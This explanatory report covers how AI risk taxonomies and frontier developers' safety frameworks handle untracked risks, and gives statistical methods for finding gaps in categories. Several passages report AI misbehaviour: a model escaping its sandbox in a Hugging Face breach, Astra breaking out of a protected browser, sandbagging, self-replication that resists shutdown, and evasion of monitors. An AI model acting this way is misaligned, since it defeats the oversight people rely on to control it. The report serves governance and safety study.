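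The registry also keeps several kinds of residual case separate. It marks 36 of its 487 records (7.4%) "out of scope" because they fall outside a widely used list of security risks for software agents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation. It quarantines another 52 leads that had no retrievable source and excludes them from all statistics. In 113 records, the curator chose a label for the agent's role but flagged it as debatable. This flag is especially useful because it lets readers test how much the doubtful cases matter. Among records in which the agent itself acted, 33% involved real harm. That figure would range from 27% to 42% if all the debatable labels went one way or the other.

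Sources may lack the information that a compulsory field requires. Kumar and colleagues left the agents' level of tool privilege and the size of financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. They also mapped every record within OWASP's scope to at least one risk, but they did so partly with rules they had written for the purpose. The lack of unmapped cases is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

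One curator assigned or settled the original labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see them, so the researchers rightly report no agreement figure. The registry's finer categories may be harder to apply consistently than the broad ones on which MIT's two experts disagreed, but nobody has measured this yet.

### How thinly existing frameworks cover agents

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the eight public risk categories of Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, with 18 outside frameworks, including laws and standards. Agentic AI had a close match in five frameworks, a weaker match in two (the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework), and no match in the other 11. Bias and fairness had a close match in 12.

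They explain the gap mainly by timing, since the binding frameworks were complete before companies began to use agents widely. They also prefer "named gaps over weak matches", meaning that auditors should be told when a framework does not cover something, not given a strained comparison. This is the opposite of forced fit, and it lets auditors know where to look for a supplementary standard.

The count of 11 probably exaggerates the gap. It includes specialised standards, such as one on data privacy processes, that nobody would expect to cover agents. It also includes the MIT AI Risk Repository, although the version Eticas used already had a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which covers much the same subject as a subgroup of the Eticas category. Eticas's auditors made the comparisons by hand and describe them as tentative. The firm also sells audits, so it benefits if clients believe that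 existing rules are insufficient. A second team working from the same 18 documents might well count nine or ten frameworks without a match, which would still be about half.

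## How AI developers' safety frameworks treat risks they do not track

The companies that build the most advanced AI models try to anticipate harm, whereas incident databases record it afterwards. In their safety frameworks, the companies name a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and set out how they will test models for each one and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. A risk on this list can delay a release by weeks, but even a serious risk usually has no such effect if it is missing from the list.

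### How a tracked category works

A tracked category is a risk for which a developer sets capability thresholds and required safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these steps in detail.

1. OpenAI works out how a model could cause severe harm, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical.
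2. It runs automated tests on every covered model before release and compiles the results in a report.
3. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests.
4. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development.
5. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

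Other developers work in a similar way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists set times for tests and conditions for halting development among the features their policies share.

This process delayed a model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

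All of this happened because cybersecurity was on the list. If Astra had shown an alarming ability that fit none of OpenAI's categories, the company could still have delayed the release, but its framework would not have required any test, threshold or safeguard.

### The search for "unknown unknowns"

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta (OpenAI, 2023), tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and created a workstream for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk and propose adding them, with draft wording and a summary of the evidence for and against. Because the team reported every month, a proposed category could in principle have reached the leadership quickly.

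OpenAI also justified the short list as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. On this view, even an unforeseen disaster would probably involve hacking, weapons expertise, persuasion or autonomous action, so one of the existing tests would detect it. This is a better defence than claiming the list is complete, but it works only if the categories are broad, and OpenAI narrowed or removed three of the four in version 2.

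Version 2 of OpenAI's framework replaced the workstream that searched for unknown unknowns with a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside experts. OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and to review the framework at least once a year. The change log lists twelve changes, but the removal of the workstream is not among them. The holistic assessment may serve the same purpose, but the framework no longer gives a named team the duty to argue for new categories.

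### Five conditions for joining the list

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
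- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

Three areas met all five. OpenAI put another five into "research categories", and persuasion into neither group.

| Status | Areas | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
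| Tracked category | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Test every covered model, add safeguards when it crosses a threshold, publish results for major releases |
| Research category | Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation; sandbagging (hiding abilities during tests); undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Study how harm could arise, develop tests, review the findings periodically, publish summaries where feasible |
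| Neither | Persuasion | Nothing under this framework; usage rules and misuse investigations still apply |

These conditions are meant to exclude some harms. An office agent that pays a fraudster causes far too little damage to count as severe. The gradual loss of professional skills, which La Malfa and colleagues found in their scenarios of agents at work, is not instantaneous, and people can often retrain. These exclusions are defensible in a framework for catastrophes, and OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms. The measurability condition is harder to defend, because whether a risk meets it depends on how far the science has advanced, not on how dangerous the risk is.

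### A new risk seldom has a test

To measure a new risk, researchers have to decide what the harm would look like, find a task that predicts it, and check that models that do well on the task are more dangerous. Developers have the most reason to do this work for risks they already track, so an untracked risk can stay untracked because no one has developed a test for it.

The condition is still reasonable, because if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold either has no effect or takes effect whenever somebody at the company feels uneasy. OpenAI's research categories address the lack of tests by committing the company to develop them. However, the categories set no deadline, and somebody has to notice a risk before the research can begin.

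OpenAI is less strict about measurement once it tracks a risk. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. No test measures that directly, so the company also relies on "holistic judgment". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI therefore responds to uncertainty about a tracked risk with more caution, even though uncertainty can keep a risk from being tracked in the first place.

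In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for a better test. A developer could treat an unlisted risk the same way, by requiring a written analysis whenever no test exists.

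### Autonomy as a research category

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked model autonomy as a category. Version 2 split it into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. The other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became research categories because OpenAI did not consider its account of how they could cause harm mature enough. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

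Under OpenAI's framework, long-range autonomy has consequences mainly when combined with a tracked category. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as a "potential response". Suppose an agent can manage a company's accounts for a week without supervision, but is not High at hacking, biology or AI research. The framework would require OpenAI to test the agent if it substantially advanced the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff used it. But those tests would measure the tracked capabilities, and the agent's autonomy alone would not trigger any safeguard.

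The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for its clearer structure and for taking misaligned models inside the company seriously, but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's table of thresholds supports this objection, since only the entry for High cybersecurity requires such safeguards, and only for large-scale internal use.

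OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a missing category does not explain it. Version 2 of its framework warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing, the isolation of a test environment. The problem was how OpenAI applied the category. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do.

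### Should OpenAI have dropped persuasion?

The 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model High for persuasion if its content could match the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI said it removed the persuasion category mainly because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring after release. OpenAI kept some of the old category by moving social engineering into long-range autonomy and deception of the people overseeing a model into undermining safeguards.

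In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasoning for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that OpenAI should still watch for a model that reaches its former Critical level for persuasion. He also consulted OpenAI's model o3, and its response included a recommendation to bring persuasion back at least as a research category.

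That suggestion is hard to rebut, because a research category does not have to meet the five conditions. It only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm, and a model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything would clearly have that potential. OpenAI's argument is stronger for ordinary political propaganda, because misuse is easier to detect by monitoring how people use a product than by testing it before release. But monitoring would detect an extraordinarily persuasive model only after it had begun talking to the public.

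Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction five months later, in September, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold builds on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. At least one developer therefore thought it knew enough to set a threshold, although that does not show how well its tests predict real manipulation.

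### Manipulation returns in a legal document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its four risk categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a similar risk to manipulation, from its Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier. The new framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, down to roughly SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

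In practice, less has changed than the new list suggests. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other categories, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and, largely as it did in 2025, thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Loss of control has tiers that describe agents' abilities fairly concretely. A model in the top tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works by itself for long periods, and can evade human control without reliable detection. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory as well, apart from the parts on self-improvement. The new document does not replace the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two lists with different definitions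 of severe harm.

### Safeguards that do not depend on a category

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Constantin calls this a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December.

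The measures OpenAI has already introduced suggest what the rewrite may include. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

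This safeguard applies to a model because it is generally capable and has tools, regardless of which tracked category it has reached. An agent that did something no framework had listed could still set off an alarm if its actions resembled a behaviour the investigators look for. In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It is working on a framework to make this a rule but so far offers only initial guidelines.

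In 2023, OpenAI explicitly made one team responsible for looking for unknown risks, but it is unclear who there would now look for a risk outside the tracked categories. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. These are the three tracked categories. The head of safety may well be responsible for everything else, and the spokesperson may not have listed every role.

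### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

The threshold for misaligned AI depends more on a system's position than on its field. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. This is close to a category for agents, but it covers only systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. An office agent that empties a bank account would not qualify.

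Anthropic means its category for automated research to cover fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now it tests only for AI research. It started there partly because AI research is easier to assess and because faster AI research could quickly bring about the threats in the other fields.

For non-catastrophic concerns, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The 2024 version of its framework also had something like OpenAI's research categories. Anthropic committed to keep investigating cyber operations without setting a threshold for required safeguards, and left out persuasion because it did not yet understand the risk well enough.

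Anthropic can revise its safety policy quickly. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them in the five months after version 3.0. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop CBRN weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. Both changes subdivided fields that the policy already covered. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

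Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk from Anthropic's models. In these reports, the company can discuss a danger before setting a threshold for it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". An outsider would therefore have trouble noticing a risk that Anthropic had left out.

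Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation, 16 months after it published its first framework in May 2024, is a clearer case of a developer adding a new kind of risk to its list. In April 2026, DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields, which help it spot less extreme risks in those fields sooner but do not identify new fields. For finding new fields, Flynn and colleagues mention "systematic risk identification" as part of the company's wider assessment. DeepMind also applies some safeguards before a model reaches any threshold.

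All three companies can amend their lists much faster than the EU can add an area to Annex III. They can also remove a category just as quickly, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

### A fixed list and a compulsory search

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is for makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories must always assess four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and must also look for risks beyond that list.

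Signatories must also search for other risks, using Appendix 1 of the chapter. They start with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples to consider, including major accidents, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories then look at possible sources of risk, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, which tools it can use and how closely people oversee it. Finally, they decide whether each candidate meets the definition of a systemic risk. If one does, they must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as they do for the four specified risks.

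This design avoids much of the measurability problem because a risk can be identified without a test. The Code normally asks for measurable tiers afterwards, but it allows other criteria when tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four. It makes no such exception for manipulation, which is one of the four, so OpenAI's exploratory approach seems to fall short of the Code. However, the published document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have set tiers in its full framework.

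There is little public evidence that the search for risks beyond the Code's four has found any. OpenAI lists only those four. DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, but that is also one of the four. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy does not show whether it has identified others. Signatories send detailed reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office but need not publish them in full, so one may have identified another risk without the public knowing.

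It is hard to tell from a published framework how carefully a company examined a risk it left out. For example, the EU's Code of Practice names public mental health as something to consider, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was studying how its models affect emotional well-being, outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have examined this risk and concluded that it was not systemic, or it may have examined it only briefly. The published framework would look the same in both cases. Each added risk also means more work for the company, which itself decides whether to add it. The AI Office could ask signatories which risks they considered and rejected, and why.

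| Framework | Tracked or specified categories | Status of unlisted risks | Route to promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 beta | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | A workstream searches for "unknown unknowns" | Preparedness team makes the case, Safety Advisory Group assesses it, leadership decides |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Research for five areas; general policies for the rest | Risk meets five conditions, Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides |
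| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | General risk assessment may identify them | Safety Advisory Group or senior staff propose, legal department oversees the update; assessment at least once a year |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Usage policy and research on social effects | New version of the policy; under the 2024 rules, the board approves |
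| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (2026) | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Risk identification within the wider assessment; standard safeguards | New version with a critical capability level |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must search for them | Signatory finds the risk systemic and must then assess it |

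## How to measure whether a set of categories has gaps

Once people have sorted enough cases with a list of categories, analysts can use the results to look for gaps in five ways. None is reliable alone. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a study.

### Is the residual share rising?

The residual share is the proportion of all classified cases that fall in the residual category. A rise from one year to the next may mean that new kinds of case are appearing, but small counts also fluctuate by chance.

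Suppose a database has 12 of 400 cases under "other" one year and 30 of 400 the next (invented numbers). The share has risen from 3% to 7.5%. To test the rise, the analyst pools both years, which gives 42 ÷ 800 = 5.25%, and divides the difference by the variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (0.075 − 0.03) ÷ √[0.0525 × 0.9475 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 2.85

If nothing had really changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about four times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation. A confidence interval is more useful because it also estimates the size of the rise, which here is between about 1.4 and 7.6 percentage points. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used confidence intervals to compare how common each category was in developers' documentation, in the MIT AI Risk Repository and among reported incidents.

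The test doesn't show why the share rose. Coders may have had less time or worse information, as in the medical and software records. The test also treats every case as independent, so it overstates the evidence if one famous event entered the database as 15 separate records. In a very large database, even a trivial rise passes the test. With 40,000 cases a year, an increase from 3.0% to 3.3% gives a *z* of 2.4.

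A steady share of unfamiliar cases can also be misleading, because rapid growth in familiar incidents can hide a new problem. Thirty unfamiliar cases are 7.5% of 400 incidents but only 3% of 1,000.

### What do the residual cases have in common?

If the share of cases in the residual category has risen, the next step is to read those cases. Two people can sort the original descriptions into themes without looking at the existing categories. For thousands of cases, software can convert each description into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then group them. The figure to calculate is the share of residual cases in the largest theme.

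Suppose 14 of the 30 residual cases in the invented database's second year involve an agent that exceeded its permissions, compared with one of the 12 in the first year. Without these cases, "other" would have grown only from 11 to 16, a rise that chance could easily produce (*z* is about 1). Most of the rise therefore comes from one kind of case, and a category for it would probably help. If the 30 cases had fallen into 25 unrelated groups, a new category would have helped little.

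In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study how organisations respond to AI incidents. They started from an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, built from published frameworks. A language model extracted the responses from news articles and drafted categories for them. The researchers then grouped the drafts that matched nothing in the MIT taxonomy into four new categories, including legal enforcement and denial. The added entries accounted for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the database. That figure overstates the gaps in the original taxonomy, which was meant for measures that reduce risk, because some of the added responses, such as denial, do not reduce it.

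A large theme among incidents that fit no category is a gap only if it matters for the scheme's purpose. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked a list of security risks in language-model software against 6,639 incidents. They found 2,394 (36%) out of scope and sorted them by theme. Many involved harms such as faulty facial recognition or biased hiring tools. Such harms can be serious, but they are not weaknesses in a language model, so the list does not need to cover them.

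Analysts can also label a sample of all cases from scratch, which may reveal unfamiliar cases that coders have put in named categories. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) did this with AI risks that companies disclose in their annual reports. A language model gave 96 passages 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates, and the researchers merged these into eight themes. They found no sign of a category missing from their list of ten. But merging labels can hide a new kind of case, and a sample of 96 will often contain no example of a rare one. Grouping software can instead suggest new categories where there are none, since many methods will divide any set of texts into groups.

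### Do two coders agree?

Two people who code the same cases independently will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced a measure that corrects for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

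In another invented example, two coders sort 100 incidents into "biased decision", "data leak" and "other". Each coder labels 40 incidents as biased decisions, 40 as data leaks and 20 as "other". They agree on 36 biased decisions, 36 data leaks and 18 cases of "other", or 90 in all. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64 = 0.84.

If the two coders classify the same incidents again without "other", they have to guess on the 18 cases that both had called "other", because neither remaining category fits. They agree on about nine of those cases, and on about two of the four that only one of them had called "other".

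| | With "other" | Without "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Residual share | 20% | 0% |
| Cases on which the coders agree | 90 | 83 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 36% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The fall in agreement shows that coders were forcing cases into categories that didn't fit, even though the list looks complete from the residual share alone. Having fewer categories also lowered kappa by raising chance agreement, so the clearest evidence of the poor fit is that the coders did no better than chance on the 18 cases.

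One classifier in Lambros and Wilson's study filed every incident under a named risk, although human review put about 38% of the 1,200-incident sample out of scope. A newer language model identified about half of those incidents as out of scope. Forcing incidents into named risks inflated some categories, but Lambros and Wilson found that the ranking of the risks stayed close to the one from human review.

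Coders can agree closely even when the categories don't fit. If both coders followed a rule to put unfamiliar cases under "data leak", they would agree on about 92 of the 100 incidents, more than when "other" was available. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two coders reached a kappa of 1.00 on 20 AI failures, even though one of them had flagged four as ambiguous. A very broad category, like the one that received 52% of workers' answers in La Malfa and colleagues' test, can also inflate agreement.

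Kappa can also be low when coders agree on nearly everything, which often happens with rare categories such as "other". If two coders each mark four of 100 cases "other" but overlap on only one, they agree on 94% of all cases but kappa is 0.22. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many alternatives, but publishing the full table of the coders' choices is usually enough to find gaps. The table should include blank fields, since *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* warns that analysts often overlook missing ratings.

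### How many types has nobody seen yet?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), the statistician I. J. Good published a solution that he credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new type is

*f*<sub>1</sub> ÷ *n*

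where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of cases. To see why this works, take each case out of the collection in turn and ask whether its type appears among the rest. It will be missing for exactly *f*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* cases.

Chao (1984), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, gave a lower bound on the total number of types, now called Chao1:

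*S* + *f*<sub>1</sub>² ÷ (2 × *f*<sub>2</sub>)

*S* is the number of types seen so far, and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number seen exactly twice. The second term estimates the number of unseen types. It is about right if the rare types are all equally rare, and too low if some are much rarer than others. The input is a count of how many types occurred once, twice and so on. Wang, who wrote a software function for the calculation, calls this "frequency of frequencies" data.

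Suppose 1,000 incidents contain 60 types, of which 20 occur once and 8 occur twice. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%. The lower bound on the number of types is 60 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 85, so at least 25 remain unseen. If there are exactly 25, they each have, on average, a 0.08% chance (2% ÷ 25) of appearing in the next incident, so a database can seem complete while many types are missing from it.

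Another formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new types will appear in a further batch of cases. In this example, it predicts about two new types in the next 100 incidents. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), the estimate works well until the original sample has doubled in size but can become unstable beyond that.

Analysts have to define the types from the text of the cases, because they could never find a new type if they used the closed list to define them. A new type may still fit an existing category, so it is not always a gap. If only five of the 20 types seen once fit no category, the chance that the next case is a new type that fits no category is about 0.5%.

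The results also depend on how finely the analyst divides the types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting near-duplicates separately inflates the number of types seen only once. If ten of the 20 were variants of common types, the estimates would fall to 1% and about 56 types. The worst-case figures in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) imply that the typical sampling error with 1,000 cases can reach about 2.5 percentage points, although it is smaller for most mixtures of types.

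A more serious problem is that both formulas assume the next case comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. New models, tools and users change the mixture of AI incidents. An agent first released this year contributed nothing to last year's count of types seen once. The 2% and the Chao1 estimate are therefore both likely to be too low.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to testing AI agents. A developer who recalculates an ordinary estimate after every test may stop when the estimate is low by chance. The paper's method avoids this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some limit, such as 10%. The gambler gains a little from each test that reveals nothing new and loses when a new type appears. Once the gambler has 20 times the starting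 money, the developer can stop, with at most a 5% risk of stopping too early.

Li and colleagues tried the method on recorded sessions of coding agents. A language model and clustering software had sorted the agents' failures into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. All the sessions came from one fixed collection, so the source could not change during the experiment. The method can correct for a difference between testing and real use, but only if the developer knows what the difference is, and developers seldom know how customers will use an agent next year.

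### Would last year's list have covered this year's cases?

Back-testing measures how fast a set of categories goes out of date. An analyst takes the categories, definitions and coding instructions as they stood on a certain date. Coders then apply them to later cases, with the option to answer "none of these", and count the cases that don't fit.

Suppose coders use a list frozen at the end of 2024 and find that 35 of 500 incidents from 2025 fit no category (invented numbers). This 7% rate alone doesn't show that the list has become outdated, because some incidents did not fit it even when it was new. The coders therefore also need to classify incidents from 2024, preferably ones that the list's designers did not use. If 15 of 500 of these fit no category, the misfit rate has risen from 3% to 7%, and the test for residual shares gives a *z* of 2.9. If the four quarters of 2025 had 5, 7, 10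 and 13 misfits among 125 incidents each, the quarterly rate would have risen from 4% to just over 10%.

Back-testing directly measures the effect of changes in the source, so it does not assume the source is stable. It can also check the Good-Turing estimate. If the formula predicts two new types in the next 100 incidents and nine appear, the source has probably changed.

A back-test can be too favourable, because coders who know what happened later may stretch an old definition to include it. A full test also needs categories that were fixed before the period being tested, and coders who are free to answer "none". Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, reports that a new taxonomy covered 100% of 133 incidents from May to November 2025. But the literature search behind the taxonomy also ran until November 2025, and Huwyler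 had used the AI Incident Database, the source of the 133 incidents, to help decide which threats to include. Huwyler mentions neither a "none" option nor a second coder. The result shows that someone could assign every incident to a category, but the categories may not have fitted every incident.

Popchanovska and colleagues ran a better test, using 50 articles they had not used to build their taxonomy. The categories were sufficient for all 50. The researchers rightly call this result supportive rather than conclusive, because they had chosen the articles by keyword and some of the incidents were also in the databases they had used.

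### Counting harm instead of cases

All five measurements count a misspelt email and a death as one case each. To weight cases by harm, an analyst gives each one a number, such as the money lost or points on a severity scale, and calculates

weighted residual share = harm in residual cases ÷ harm in all cases

Suppose the 370 named cases in the invented database have 460 severity points in total. Of the 30 residual cases, 28 have one point each and two have 100 each, for a total of 228. The weighted residual share is 228 ÷ 688 = 33%, compared with 7.5% when every case counts equally. If a coder lowered one of the two worst cases to a single point, the weighted share would drop to 22%. Analysts should therefore fix the weights before they code, publish both the weighted and unweighted shares, and read the most serious cases individually.

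In real data, the number of incident records can be very different from the amount of harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because a single record can cover many conversations, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues also estimate how much people use the systems, since wider use can increase harm even if the systems become no more dangerous.

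The ranking of categories can also depend on whether all scenarios are counted or only the critical ones. La Malfa and colleagues' generated scenarios included 1,782 about workers losing skills and 82 about workers losing jobs. The language model rated about half of the job-loss scenarios critical, but at most two of those about skills.

*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) extended the original kappa measure of agreement between coders so that some disagreements count more than others. For example, confusing two minor kinds of error could count less than filing a dangerous failure under a harmless category.

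Harm is the hardest thing to include in estimates of unseen types. An analyst could estimate the harm to expect from new types in the next case by adding up the harm from types seen only once and dividing by the number of cases. But this estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes a rare disaster. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if a single failure could do unlimited damage.

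### Which measurement finds which misfit

| Kind of misfit | Most useful measurement | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outside every category | Residual share, themes and back-testing; Good-Turing and Chao1 for types not yet seen | Similar cases accumulate under "other" |
| Between two categories | Kappa | Most disagreements involve the same two categories |
| In several categories at once | Kappa, with one label per case and then with several | Coders agree more once they can choose several labels |
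| Wrong unit | Reading the text for themes | One event involves several systems, or one model lies behind many records |
| Changed after classification | Back-testing on the same systems at a later date | The old category no longer matches what the system does |

Coders need to be able to choose several labels because a table of disagreements alone cannot show whether categories overlap or the boundary between them is unclear. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation, which fits three of their categories equally well.

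When a system changes after it has been classified, as with the writing assistant that can now make purchases, the change is easy to miss because the record still looks correct. Reclassifying a random sample of older systems each year would show how often this happens.

A database can use the wrong unit for its records without any calculation revealing the error. Suppose ten agents together cause a failure and the database has one record for each agent. All ten records may fit a category, both coders may agree on them, and nothing goes under "other". Somebody has to read the records together to notice that they describe one event.

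## How to design categories so that new agentic systems are not under-scrutinised

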